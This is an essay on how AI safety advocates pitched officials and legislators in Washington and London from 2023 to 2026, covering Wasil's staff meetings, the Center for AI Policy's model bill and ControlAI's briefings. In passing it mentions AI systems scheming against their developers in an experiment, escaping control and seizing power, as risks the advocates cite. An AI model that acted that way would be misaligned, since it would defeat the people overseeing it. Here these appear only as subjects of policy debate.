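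Ball's response to one outside proposal shows how an official might weigh a request for safeguards. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress wanted the government to lease federal land for AI data centres in return for cybersecurity guarantees written into the leases. Ball accepted that the security concern was real but objected to the mechanism, because once the government is the landlord it can write whatever it likes into a lease. The administration chose to put less emphasis on federal land, though in September 2025 the Department of Energy invited proposals for data centres at the Idaho National Laboratory and required each to include a security plan. The interviewer, a colleague of Fist's, had a stake in the idea. The disagreement was about what else the government might do with its power as landlord, not about how dangerous AI was.

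Buchanan, from the other party, gives similar advice. He served in the Biden White House from 2021 to January 2025, eventually as special adviser on AI. He now works at SAIS, the international affairs school of Johns Hopkins University, and advises Anthropic and other companies. "You shouldn't win policy fights based on passion," he told ChinaTalk. He recommends bringing data and understanding the technology, because few people in government understand it. He thinks technical knowledge of subjects like the supply chain for chipmaking equipment is valuable whether it comes from an official or a think tank.

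His main example is the export controls of October 2022, which restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Buchanan and a few colleagues arrived in 2021 convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. They had published much of the argument in 2019 and 2020 but could not yet prove it, and the rest of the government was busy with COVID, Afghanistan and then Ukraine. When Buchanan made a point in one meeting, someone replied that "Professor Buchanan" had worked out the theory but the meeting was about practice. The policy took more than a year to get through, even with support from the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan. If insiders with offices next to the White House needed that long, a visitor with a half-hour meeting can hardly expect a quick decision.

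Buchanan says nobody raised the objection he considers strongest, which is that the government couldn't enforce the rules because the responsible bureau at the Commerce Department has long been short of money. He rejects the conclusion but takes the problem seriously. Advocates of testing or licensing AI models face the same objection, and a proposal that specifies the staff and budget for enforcement at least gives officials a concrete plan to defend.

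Buchanan's confidence that facts mostly prevail warrants some skepticism. He was talking about a fight his side had won, and he admitted that his picture might be "too rosy". He said the controls had stuck despite Nvidia's opposition, but the Trump administration had lifted a ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China in July 2025, according to the Statecraft interview. He also acknowledged that lobbying by companies with a stake in the outcome remains central to how the government makes decisions.

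### Whether to mention superintelligence

Ball is the clearest example of an official who does not find talk of superintelligence absurd. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, that he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at more than 80%, perhaps 90%, so an advocate would not have needed to defend the premise to him. He also uses much of the forums' vocabulary, including "threat model" and "AGI-pilled", which means convinced that AI matching human abilities is coming.

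Ball accepts the first step of the five-step case for loss of control set out earlier, that AI will outperform people at most mental work. He doubts that anyone will ever fully "solve" alignment, so he probably has little objection to the third step either. He disagrees near the end of the argument, because he thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that an AI would turn on humanity and seize power. He argues that the most successful conquerors of modern times are companies, because war is expensive and trade creates wealth, so an AI that wanted power would do better by making itself economically valuable. Physical systems also change slowly. Some American nuclear submarines won't retire until the 2050s, and he expects it to take 15 or 20 years, perhaps more, to connect the military's equipment to a common system.

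Interviewer Rob Wiblin suggested that armies might let AI make their decisions because human commanders could no longer keep up with a rival's machines. Ball replied that he had seen the opposite in government, where the Pentagon was struggling to use even current AI, and that no democratic leader would have reason to hand over that much control. He granted that autocracies were harder to predict. The Pentagon's slow start in 2025 is poor evidence, though, about two decades in which Ball himself expects superintelligence to arrive.

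Other dangers moved him more. He worries that AI will do most mental work, leaving a few owners collecting the proceeds and everyone else without much economic purpose. On deliberate misuse, he mocked the argument that a terrorist who starts a pandemic would bear the legal liability, and he thinks AI companies must help prevent some well-known harms. Yet he opposes most regulation proposed so far because he fears that rules written early will lock in a bad arrangement. An advocate who convinced him of the danger would still need to address that fear to win his support for a bill, perhaps with an expiry date or a duty that can change as the technology does.

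Ball also thinks the subject suits Republicans better than Democrats. He told Statecraft that people who had tried to raise concerns about catastrophic risk found individual Democrats sympathetic. But he thinks the party itself responds only when someone can explain why a biological attack is a problem for the teachers' unions, civil liberties groups and school bus drivers. He said that Republicans rally behind large, simple goals, and that the main worries of AI safety advocates are about values and human control, which conservatives already care about.

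His account of the Democrats relies on what other people told him about their meetings. He says he has seen prominent Republicans take up the issue but doesn't name them. He was also defending his own November 2024 prediction that a Trump administration might treat AI safety better than a Democratic one. Later events support him only in part, since the Trump allies who signed the Humans First letter took up the cause but the administration went on to attack EA.

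Buchanan takes very powerful AI seriously. Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, interviewed him at length about preparing for systems that could outperform people at almost any mental task. But he told ChinaTalk that he and his colleagues had defended the chip controls without relying on that prospect, pointing instead to nuclear weapons, codebreaking and other uses of the same chips. Officials who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could therefore support the controls for reasons they already accepted. He called such measures "robustly good". This approach works only for proposals that are useful without superintelligence, so it can't be used to argue for a ban on building superintelligence.

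Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, has been the most openly hostile of the three. In a social media post, he called AI safety advocates out of touch and urged them to talk to people in "the real world" who use, sell and adopt AI. He posted it during a public quarrel between AI safety groups and OpenAI and David Sacks, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Krishnan had been a general partner at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, which opposes strict AI rules. His background makes him a biased judge, but advocates could respond to his criticism with evidence such as a hospital or bank describing an AI failure in its own work.

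### The silence of career officials

None of these three White House advisers was a career civil servant, which affected what they wanted from visitors. Ball says applicants for political jobs in the Trump administration had to show that they could predict the president's position on a subject he had never discussed with them, and argue convincingly for the prediction. An appointee chosen this way is likely to want a similar argument that the president would support a proposal. The president had told Ball's office to achieve American dominance in AI, so anyone making a case for testing models would have had to explain how testing served that goal.

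In his interview, Ball describes career officials as a source of delay, people who have been in their jobs for 30 years and send back comments that a plan isn't feasible. Until the last minute, he showed each agency only the parts of the Action Plan that concerned it, partly to limit such comments and partly to prevent leaks. He also used AI to simulate the agencies' objections in advance, so he evidently thought some were worth answering. Buchanan speaks more warmly, describing Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, as one of the best civil servants he ever worked with. He says the activist Laura Loomer got Nguyen fired. Whatever the full story, the dismissal gives other officials a reason to keep their opinions of outside groups to themselves.

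Officials can't create new legal powers, so a request that suits Congress can be useless in an agency. A congressional office could act on a request to support a ban on superintelligence, but a Commerce Department official has no authority to impose one. The official's opinion can still matter, because congressional offices sometimes want officials' help with draft bills, as three did on Ball's first morning. An official who considers a proposal unworkable may end up advising the staffer who liked it.

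First-person accounts from British and European civil servants are scarcer still. Britain's Civil Service Code forbids officials to disclose official information without authority, even after they leave. Officials testify to parliamentary committees on behalf of their ministers, so hearings rarely reveal their personal views of lobbyists. The code also covers civil servants at the AI Security Institute, the British government's centre for testing advanced AI, which is part of the science and technology department. European Union staff have a similar duty of confidentiality that outlasts their employment, and it covers the Commission officials who met lobbyists while drafting the AI Act.

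British departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations, and European commissioners publish lists of their meetings with lobbyists. These lists can show that a meeting took place and what it was generally about, but not what the official thought of the visitor.

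## Advocates who brought policy proposals: meetings from 2023 to 2025

Ball and Buchanan both wanted visitors to bring a proposal that someone in government could carry out. Two sets of AI safety advocates learned from their own meetings that staff wanted the same thing. Akash Wasil took ideas for regulation to congressional offices in 2023, and staff kept asking him for a bill. The Center for AI Policy wrote a bill and spent more than a year promoting it. Nearly all the staff reactions in both accounts were reported by the advocates, not by the staff.

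### Wasil's two months of meetings

In March 2023 Wasil began working on policy projects at CAIS, the non-profit that later helped start Humans First. He helped CAIS respond to a request for public comments on AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, and wondered how policymakers would react to his ideas. His only political experience was writing for a student political review and taking part in a university politics institute.

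Wasil asked 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance for advice. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and one fairly prominent figure told him not to go. CAIS approved the trip, though Wasil says the idea was his own. Later that year he described it in a LessWrong dialogue, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, in which he appears as Orpheus and answers questions from hath.

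In May and June 2023 he held 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff. He arranged them by sending one short email to staffers who handled technology policy. The email named CAIS, described its work in one or two bullet points, and used another to mention the comment he was writing. He was impressed by the number of replies and doubted that an email on any other subject would have gotten as many. ChatGPT was about six months old at the time. The staffers who replied were presumably more curious about AI than those who didn't, so his impressions may not hold for Congress as a whole.

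Most of the staff Wasil met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, the junior staff who answer constituents' mail. A few were legislative directors. He met them in their offices or on Zoom and first asked whether they had questions or wanted him to start. They usually wanted him to start. He introduced himself and CAIS, said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined a few ideas from his comment, and paused for questions.

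From the end of May, Wasil could also cite the CAIS statement, which he had helped draft. In this single sentence, leading AI researchers and company heads called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He later guessed that helping to draft it had done over 100 times more good than many of his other projects.

Some staff asked Wasil about extinction. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China. Many asked basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced systems. He had expected ridicule and met very little. He says some staffers already worried about something like Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films.

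But their concern rarely led them to act. Staffers told him they were glad somebody else was thinking about the problem but had no plans to work on it themselves. About 10% of offices were considering a bill of their own or a leading role in someone else's. He counted roughly four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were well placed to help advance a bill, which is 6% to 8% of his meetings. He thought finding such allies probably accounted for most of the trip's value.

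Wasil warned that staff are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never tell him he had wasted their time, so he gave more weight to what they did afterwards. Some sent follow-up questions or introduced him to colleagues, some sent him work their offices were drafting, and a few introduced him to members of Congress, two in total. These responses came from a minority of the offices, but they are better evidence that staff valued the meetings than the gratitude he met nearly everywhere, since a staffer who is only being polite has no reason to show a stranger an unfinished draft.

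### The bill and the one-page summary

Many staffers asked Wasil for draft legislation, often for the licensing scheme in his comment, but he didn't have any. He had come to raise awareness and get feedback, so he had no request of the kind the visitors' guides recommend. He concluded that people take an advocate more seriously when a short version of the idea has been written as a bill.

An advocate who drafts legislative text for a licensing scheme has to decide which office will issue licences, under what conditions, and what happens to a company that ignores the requirement. A staffer can forward the draft to a committee or to the lawyers who write bills for Congress, and they can object to particular clauses. The staffer also doesn't have to reconstruct the scheme from notes.

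Wasil also wished he had carried a printed one-page summary of CAIS and his regulatory ideas from the start, rather than from about halfway through. He said he would have written something much shorter than the full comment, which ran to more than 20 pages. He doesn't report whether the later meetings went better, and any improvement might have come from practice or from the CAIS statement, which appeared during the same weeks.

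His other main choice was to present loss of control as one item in a longer list of threats and rarely as his main point. For the list, he drew on an overview of catastrophic risks by CAIS director Dan Hendrycks, which also covers deliberate misuse and the pressure competitors put on each other to cut corners.

Listing several risks lets a staffer support safeguards without deciding whether the argument for loss of control is right. Suppose a staffer gives that five-step argument a 33% chance of being right, and thinks there is a 30% chance that terrorists or hostile states will cause a catastrophe with AI. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is about 53%.

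The drawback of presenting a list of threats is that a legislator can pick the most familiar one and leave the rest. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King published a two-page framework on AI risks in April 2024 and turned it into a bill that December. The bill covered the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and had no provision for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Nothing connects the bill to Wasil's meetings, but a list of threats could produce one like it.

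Wasil said in the dialogue that if he were doing it again, he would probably emphasise loss of control more. He partly blamed the culture among AI policy people in Washington, which he thought discouraged advocates from saying plainly what they believed. He conceded that some of them would lose influence by being fully direct. In a later comment, he said he also saw more need to explain sudden gains in AI capability, especially from systems that automate AI research, and that policymakers were now more interested in the subject.

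He went further when he reviewed the dialogue more than a year after the meetings. By then, he wrote, everyone accepted that AI mattered for national security, so advocates gained little by repeating it. He said they should explain particular dangers clearly, above all misalignment, and bring draft legislative language or memos with specific requests for specific agencies.

He also wanted them to respond to what he called Washington's standard playbook for dangerous technologies, which is to make sure the United States develops them first. That playbook assumes the danger comes from adversaries developing the technology sooner, and it fails if the first country to build it can't control it.

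Wasil added that the government will judge any agreement with other countries mainly by American interests, which advocates who speak for "humanity" tend to forget. He recommended writing for a "reasonable newcomer", such as a national security expert whose boss has just told them to find out what is going on with advanced AI. This advice is plausible and fits what Ball said about appointees, but Wasil drew it from further experience in policy work and never tried two versions of a pitch on similar offices.

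### A sceptical reply

A commenter on the dialogue, who had been among the first people to work on AI policy in Washington in 2018, doubted many of Wasil's impressions. He wrote that many staffers get their jobs because they are good at pretending to listen. Wasil hoped that exposing staff to AI risk had moved it up their lists of priorities. The commenter replied that people were also pushing the other hundred items on those lists.

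He also gave a less flattering explanation for the requests for draft legislation. He said staff get annoyed when someone brings them a problem they know nothing about and expects them to think of the solution. They want the visitor to hand them a finished product, and then they rewrite parts of it or throw it in the recycling bin. Ball had noticed similar impatience in the executive branch.

The two also disagreed about the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking foolish. Wasil thought it was extremely wide because Congress had not yet made up its mind about AI. The commenter thought it was narrower, because he put the probability above 95% that people close to the military in both the United States and China were pursuing AI for weapons, economic growth and information warfare. If he was right, a staffer could be willing to discuss extinction while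 any proposal to slow American companies remained off limits.

The commenter's evidence also has weaknesses. He said he had done badly in Washington because he was socially inept, he had left domestic AI policy about three and a half years earlier, and he admitted that he didn't know how Congress made AI policy. He was describing how offices treat lobbyists in general, and someone who had a bad time there may remember the insincerity best. But he agreed that staff were unusually curious about AI, and that Wasil was right to value the relationships more than the awareness-raising. The two differ only slightly, over how to interpret the friendly majority of meetings, which Wasil had already warned might mean little.

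In the same exchange, Wasil agreed that the committee process was extremely important, especially for anyone trying to advance a specific bill. He briefly explained the process for other readers, warning that he might have made mistakes. His concession matters because most of his contacts held junior jobs in members' offices rather than on committees.

### The Center for AI Policy writes a bill

The Center for AI Policy announced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2023 with a plan that matched Wasil's advice. It said other organisations were developing ideas and building influence to use later, whereas it would write legislative text and lobby for it straight away. It wanted a federal authority that could track advanced computing hardware, license the most advanced AI systems and shut down their development in an emergency. It also promised to tell policymakers explicitly that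 extinction risk was the reason.

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the group. By December, two of its staff, Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus, were on a podcast discussing the model bill they were drafting. They had met more than 50 congressional staffers by then, according to the LessWrong post introducing the interview, *Talking with people who speak to congressional staffers*.

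Bordelon's *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* reports that CAIS and the Center for AI Policy both registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and each spent close to $100,000 on lobbying in the last three months of the year. Critics told Bordelon that the talk of extinction was a smokescreen that would raise barriers for smaller AI companies and distract from problems such as lost jobs and discrimination.

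The group's proposals partly addressed the first criticism, because the group intended the rules to apply only to the most advanced general-purpose systems and chips. The proposals offered little to a staffer whose main concern was discrimination.

### How the group put the risk to officials

In October 2023, the group's first head, Thomas Larsen, described the danger in a written comment to the National AI Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advised the White House. Larsen (2023) began by saying there was a significant chance that AI would seriously threaten national security within three to ten years. As evidence, he said that the computing power used to train AI systems had grown about 4.2-fold a year for a decade and that AI was already automating parts of AI research.

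He then described two dangers. The first was misaligned AI, which he defined as systems that "advance objectives contrary to their designers' intentions". The second was weaponisation, the use of AI to develop biological weapons, strengthen armies or attack critical infrastructure. A reader who doubted that an AI system would ever act against its makers' intentions could still accept that the second danger was real.

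The comment avoids most of the forum habits. It is about three pages long, explains its terms, and links to the supporting literature. Larsen used the word "superintelligence" only when quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had said that nobody knew how to align one. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had thought smarter-than-human AI was decades away and had changed his mind. Altman's admission is somewhat more credible because his company would have needed a licence under Larsen's proposal, though Bordelon's critics would reply that large companies can profit from licensing.

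Larsen did not mention extinction, although the group had promised two months earlier to be explicit about it with policymakers. He did write of "rogue" systems deliberately causing large-scale harm, so he hardly concealed the worry. The group's staff may have been blunter in their meetings, which were not recorded.

Larsen asked for a registry of advanced AI chips showing where they are, who owns them, what they are for and how many work together. He also wanted a federal office that could refuse to license dangerous models and pause projects in an emergency, an international agreement not to build smarter-than-human AI until it could be made safe, and more money for the Commerce Department bureau that enforces export controls.

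The extra money would have helped answer the objection Buchanan took most seriously. The registry was also easier to support, because a reader needed to believe only that governments should know where the most powerful computers are, whereas supporting the licensing office meant accepting much more of the argument.

### What offices made of the bill

The group published its first model bill in April 2024. Green-Lowe, by then executive director, called it "a safety net for the digital age" in the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation Release April 2024*. A year later, the group released a second version that relied more on private auditors and less on a new bureaucracy, to appeal to Republicans. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) would require developers to get permits based on independent audits, have the government monitor AI hardware, and give a dedicated office emergency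 powers. The group invited congressional offices to use all or any part of it.

The Center for AI Policy also made the bill easy to understand by releasing the 2025 text with a two-page summary, an explanation of each section and a brief on the reasons for the bill. A legislative assistant could read the summary before a meeting, and a committee lawyer could go straight to the clauses.

The fullest account of how offices responded is a fundraising post that Green-Lowe published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2025, when his group had about a month of funding left. He wrote that raising a ban or pause on superintelligence research tended to produce "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", while proposing mandatory security audits brought respectful interest, meetings with more senior staff, and invitations to edit and endorse bills. His group therefore asked for the strongest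 measures it thought Congress would listen to. ControlAI instead opened its meetings with the risk of extinction.

Green-Lowe's contrast is the most direct claim in either story about which pitch works, but it is hard to test. He doesn't say how many staffers heard about a pause, who raised it or how. His organisation didn't advocate a pause, so staff probably heard about it either as an aside or from someone who considered it hopeless. By 2025 his lobbyists included former congressional staffers, among them a legislative director for a Republican congressman and a technology adviser to a Democratic congresswoman, and offices might have welcomed them whatever they proposed. The contrast could still be real, since a pause is a much bigger step for a legislator to support than an audit.

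His report of what offices asked is more convincing, because the questions embarrassed the group. One of the most common questions was what another organisation thought of the policy. Staff also asked which part of the public the group represented and whom it had consulted about its bill. When the group had no good answer, it lost credibility.

An office wants to know whether a bill can pass before working on it, and support from other organisations is some evidence that it can. The group responded by talking to industry, copyright holders and critics of AI. It also recruited student groups, reasoning that twenty university groups are harder to dismiss than one.

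Staffers could also delay an answer for political reasons unrelated to the argument. In comments on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, a later post in his series, Green-Lowe said the Republican staffers he met in 2025 weren't hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. They were waiting for the Trump administration to state its position in the AI Action Plan that July, so a better pitch in May would not have moved them much.

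### Counting the results

By May 2025 the group had held 406 congressional meetings in a little under two years. Green-Lowe said it met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate for 30 minutes about once a quarter. The group averaged roughly 50 meetings a quarter, so he must have had a fairly small set of people in mind. He also counted 535 members and about 250 committees and subcommittees for his lobbyists to cover. Even with no repeat meetings, 406 meetings would have reached only about half of them.

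He acknowledged that meetings prove little, because offices will usually give even an unwelcome group a meeting or two with a junior staffer, since refusing would cause more offence. He saw better evidence in repeated meetings with legislative directors and committee lawyers, and in offices that asked for the group's opinion unprompted. Several offices had invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the group submitted fifteen.

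The group's most impressive claim is that three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe says the edits strengthened the safety provisions, for instance by protecting safety officials' financial independence or giving new powers to an agency able to use them. He won't name the offices because that would breach Washington norms, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the bills passed, which he blames on an exceptionally unproductive Congress.

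The Center for AI Policy endorsed about a dozen bills, and three sponsors quoted it in their press releases. Its *Bill Endorsements* lists Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act among the bills whose sponsors published the group's support. The group was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers. An endorsement in a press release shows that an office thought the group's name would help, or at least do no harm, but not that the group changed the bill or persuaded the sponsor.

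Similarly, Representative Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, pledged as a candidate to promote AI safety, won the group's endorsement, and later wrote to AI company heads in language that echoed its candidate questionnaire. But he may already have been interested in the issue when he made the pledge.

Green-Lowe does not name any office that introduced the model bill itself. Staff may ask for draft legislation partly to find out whether a visitor is serious, and then use the visitor's help on text they have already written. The group's offer to discreetly review any office's AI bill may have been more useful than its own bill, though it probably gained the expertise for those reviews by writing the bill.

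The group's two years of meetings also failed to get its main concern into Congress's official conclusions. Green-Lowe writes that members and staff who wanted a sober treatment of catastrophic risk worked hard on two congressional AI reports, but the final texts ignored their views. The words "existential" and "alignment" appeared only in two footnotes, which dismissed existential risk as lacking rigorous evidence.

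He was more optimistic about the press. He claimed that journalists had stopped treating groups like his as billionaires' pet projects and now described them as defenders of the public interest. The Washington Examiner's article on Horizon fellows, published six months later, suggests otherwise.

In February 2025 the group tried demonstrating AI risks instead of explaining them. Fourteen university teams brought interactive demonstrations to Capitol Hill, and Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured them for half an hour. A collaborator who was urging readers to donate reported that one staffer responded to a demonstration by saying "that's terrifying". A demonstration gives a busy staffer something to retell, much as the Sydney story did, but one secondhand remark doesn't show whether that staffer took any action afterward.

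### The money runs out

The group needed about $133,000 a month, mostly for a staff of ten, and had roughly $150,000 left when Green-Lowe made his appeal. In 2024 donors had written six-figure cheques after half-hour calls. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, the foundation that the press most often accused of steering Washington's AI debate, refused to fund the group, which lobbied more openly for strict rules than any other. MIRI also turned it down, as did several other funders close to effective altruism. Green-Lowe says that none of them gave him a specific criticism, though some had heard from third parties that the group was a poor use of money.

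A former employee later gave a less flattering explanation, saying that the group had hired too quickly, put some people in unsuitable jobs and disagreed about its direction, and that two founding members had left early. He also thought funders set too high a bar for advocacy. His most direct answer to whether the work had made a difference was "we don't really know". Because the group had already closed, he had less reason than Green-Lowe to flatter it, but he too was asking readers to fund more advocacy.

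The appeal failed, and Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the group had shut down for lack of funding. Green-Lowe had warned that closing would damage its relationships in Congress and make things harder for the next advocates. According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, its staff spent their last normal week finishing several projects, including an estimate of what the model bill would cost the government and companies. The first version of the bill had come out more than a year earlier.

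## Advocates who opened with extinction: meetings from 2024 to 2026

The Center for AI Policy had concluded that talk of banning superintelligence ended meetings. In May 2025, as the Center was running out of money, a campaigner in London reported nearly the opposite. García Martínez (2025), who works for ControlAI, a group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, wrote in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that one in three of the British legislators she met had publicly backed a statement about the risk of human extinction. Nearly everything known about ControlAI's meetings comes from its own staff and supporters.

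### Seventy briefings in Britain

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed more than 70 members of the UK's legislatures, usually with a colleague. Just over a third were members of the House of Commons (MPs), about as many sat in the unelected House of Lords, and the rest came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She held only eight other meetings with staff alone, whereas Wasil had mostly met junior staff.

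An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. Advocates therefore usually pitched directly to the person who would decide whether to sign. The briefings also lasted 45 minutes, longer than most visitors to Congress can expect.

About 80–85% of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had occasionally used ChatGPT for basic tasks such as help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more. Legislators told García Martínez that they had learned a lot and liked being able to ask "silly questions". Several said it was refreshing to hear about AI's risks after technology firms had lobbied them so much about its benefits.

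Like Wasil, García Martínez gives compliments little weight. She gives more weight to actions, such as signing the campaign statement, introducing her to a colleague, or offering to sponsor an event in Parliament. Each takes more effort or puts more of the legislator's reputation at risk than politeness requires. She also notices when a legislator writes something down, but that is weaker evidence, since people also take notes on claims they mean to check or dispute.

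### Two ways to raise extinction

García Martínez describes what happens when an advocate opens with "AI poses an extinction risk." The legislator will probably ask, "How so?", and the advocate then has to explain at once how software could kill everyone. García Martínez thinks a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to make that case alone. Scenarios such as an AI escaping its developers' control also sound abrupt to someone who hasn't heard the background.

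The other opening is to quote the 2023 CAIS statement, a single sentence that ranks extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. She then shows the legislator the list of signatories. She explains that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the scientists behind modern AI, and points out Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. When she lets legislators read the list themselves, some say, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

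If the legislator seems surprised or uneasy, the advocate says she felt the same when she saw that the people building the technology had signed. She then asks what is driving their concern before explaining how companies develop AI.

An advocate who opens this way first claims only that these people signed this sentence, which the legislator can check on the page. The advocate still has to explain the danger, but a legislator who wants to dismiss it now has to suppose that Hinton, Bengio and three company heads are mistaken or insincere. This shifts part of the burden of proof to the legislator.

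The statement gives no argument or probability estimate, so it can help an advocate get a staffer's attention but can't show that the danger is real. It is also poor support for a ban, because a well-informed staffer could point out that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it and went on building more capable systems.

How much the names should persuade a listener depends on how likely those people were to sign if there were no danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that a legislator initially sees a 5% chance that the danger is serious. She thinks such a list would be 80% likely to exist if the danger were serious and 20% likely if it weren't. Seeing the list should raise her estimate to about 17%. But if she suspects that company heads talk up their products for investors, she may think the list 60% likely to exist even without serious danger, and her estimate should then rise only to a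 little under 7%.

Some legislators say that chief executives are hyping AI to attract investment, and García Martínez calls this a fair concern. She replies that the warnings also come from scientists such as Bengio, and from Hinton, who quit Google to speak out. Current and former employees have issued similar warnings, and some were willing to give up millions of dollars in company shares to do so. Her reply shifts attention from the signatories with the most to gain to people who made sacrifices to give their warnings, though those people could be sincere and still be wrong.

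### Arguments a legislator can repeat

García Martínez bases her advice on plain speaking partly on LessWrong, quoting Yudkowsky's observation that people explaining something usually take one step back when they need to take two or more. She advises assuming no prior knowledge and replacing terms such as "AGI", "frontier systems" and "jailbreaking" with descriptions of what they refer to. She also advises explaining how AI systems work before telling newcomers that the systems can scheme. Some listeners assume that only a conscious or evil machine could scheme, so she suggests correcting that first.

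Legislators who sign will have to defend their signature to colleagues and constituents in their own words, so García Martínez cuts technical detail and offers memorable phrases, such as "AI is grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, whereas an AI system acquires its abilities from patterns in large amounts of data, and its developers can't see how it works by inspecting it. She supports this with Amodei's remark that his field understands perhaps 3% of how its systems work.

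In February 2026, the Labour peer Lord Hunt gave his own version of the argument in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (Hunt, 2026). He relied heavily on warnings from Amodei, from the head of MI5 and from the government's AI Security Institute, so the appeal to outside authorities seems to carry over when a politician repeats the argument. He also described companies racing because their competitors are racing, a point that needs no technical knowledge.

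García Martínez also argues that AI should have to meet strict safety standards because it is comparable to other high-risk industries, and those industries already have to meet them. This argument has only two premises, so a listener who finds each 80% likely should give the whole argument 64%, compared with 33% for the five-step case about loss of control. She uses bridges, medicines and aircraft as examples, but warns that the conversation can drift into bridges. The argument supports regulation more directly than prohibition, because regulators approve bridges that engineers have shown to be safe. ControlAI answers that nobody can develop superintelligence safely or controllably.

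Listeners who were unimpressed by AI were harder to persuade. One staffer told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!", a view she says was relatively common. Someone who holds it rejects the first step of the case, that AI will outperform people at most mental work, so explaining the later steps doesn't help. García Martínez responds with concrete examples of worrying behaviour, including a video of under two minutes about an experiment in which AI models schemed against their developers. She also brings newspaper articles, which legislators usually ask to keep.

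Other objections depended on legislators' unstated assumptions. One legislator told ControlAI that if a company's AI posed unacceptable risks, "the board will stop it". García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, which is easier to discuss than a flat "that won't happen".

In a follow-up, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2026) described a legislator who interrupted her halfway through an explanation to ask for a practical step. Without one, the legislator said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since mentioned the next step earlier, closer to the order that guides for visitors to Congress recommend.

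### What "one in three" measures

A public signature meets ControlAI's own test, and signing carried some risk. When the group first showed its campaign statement to staffers and MPs, the staffers and MPs said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, more than 100 legislators had signed it.

Even so, signing the statement didn't commit anyone to a ban, a budget or a vote. The statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have called extinction risk a global priority. It credits specialised AI with boosting growth and public services, but claims that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It calls on the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. Nearly two-thirds of the people briefed were peers, who don't face voters, or members of devolved legislatures, who don't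 oversee the UK government.

The people García Martínez met had also agreed to spend 45 minutes on the subject. She first looked for legislators with an interest in AI, then wrote to others and followed up persistently. She doesn't report how many never replied. About 25 of the first 70 people she met were MPs, roughly 4% of the Commons, and they were presumably more open to the subject than other MPs.

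The largest gap is the lack of a comparison group. ControlAI didn't send the statement to similar legislators without briefing them, so nobody knows how many signatories would have signed if simply asked. Later figures suggest that some would have. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026) reports 125 signatories by 5 May 2026 and a conversion rate of 48.5%, which excludes people who signed by email or before their meeting began. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings. If the rate covers all of them, briefings account for roughly 80 signatures, and about 45 people signed without one.

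According to García Martínez's own history of the campaign, the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and more constituents wrote to their MPs. The rise from one in three to nearly one in two may therefore be due as much to existing supporters as to a better pitch.

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found that it recruited at or near the fastest rate. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. They declared the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on a draft. Their comparators were all well-known, fairly successful campaigns, which makes the test harder.

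ControlAI signed up legislators of all kinds about twice as fast as Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and took about five and a half years to win 192 MPs and 54 peers. Only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were MPs, however, and among MPs alone both campaigns grew by roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which called for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But it had famous backers and a popular cause, while ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and few members knew its subject.

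### From a statement to a ban

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament then proposed legislation. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. In September he introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation* (2026). The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can disable or get around the relevant human authorities, without specifying how intelligent the system must be.

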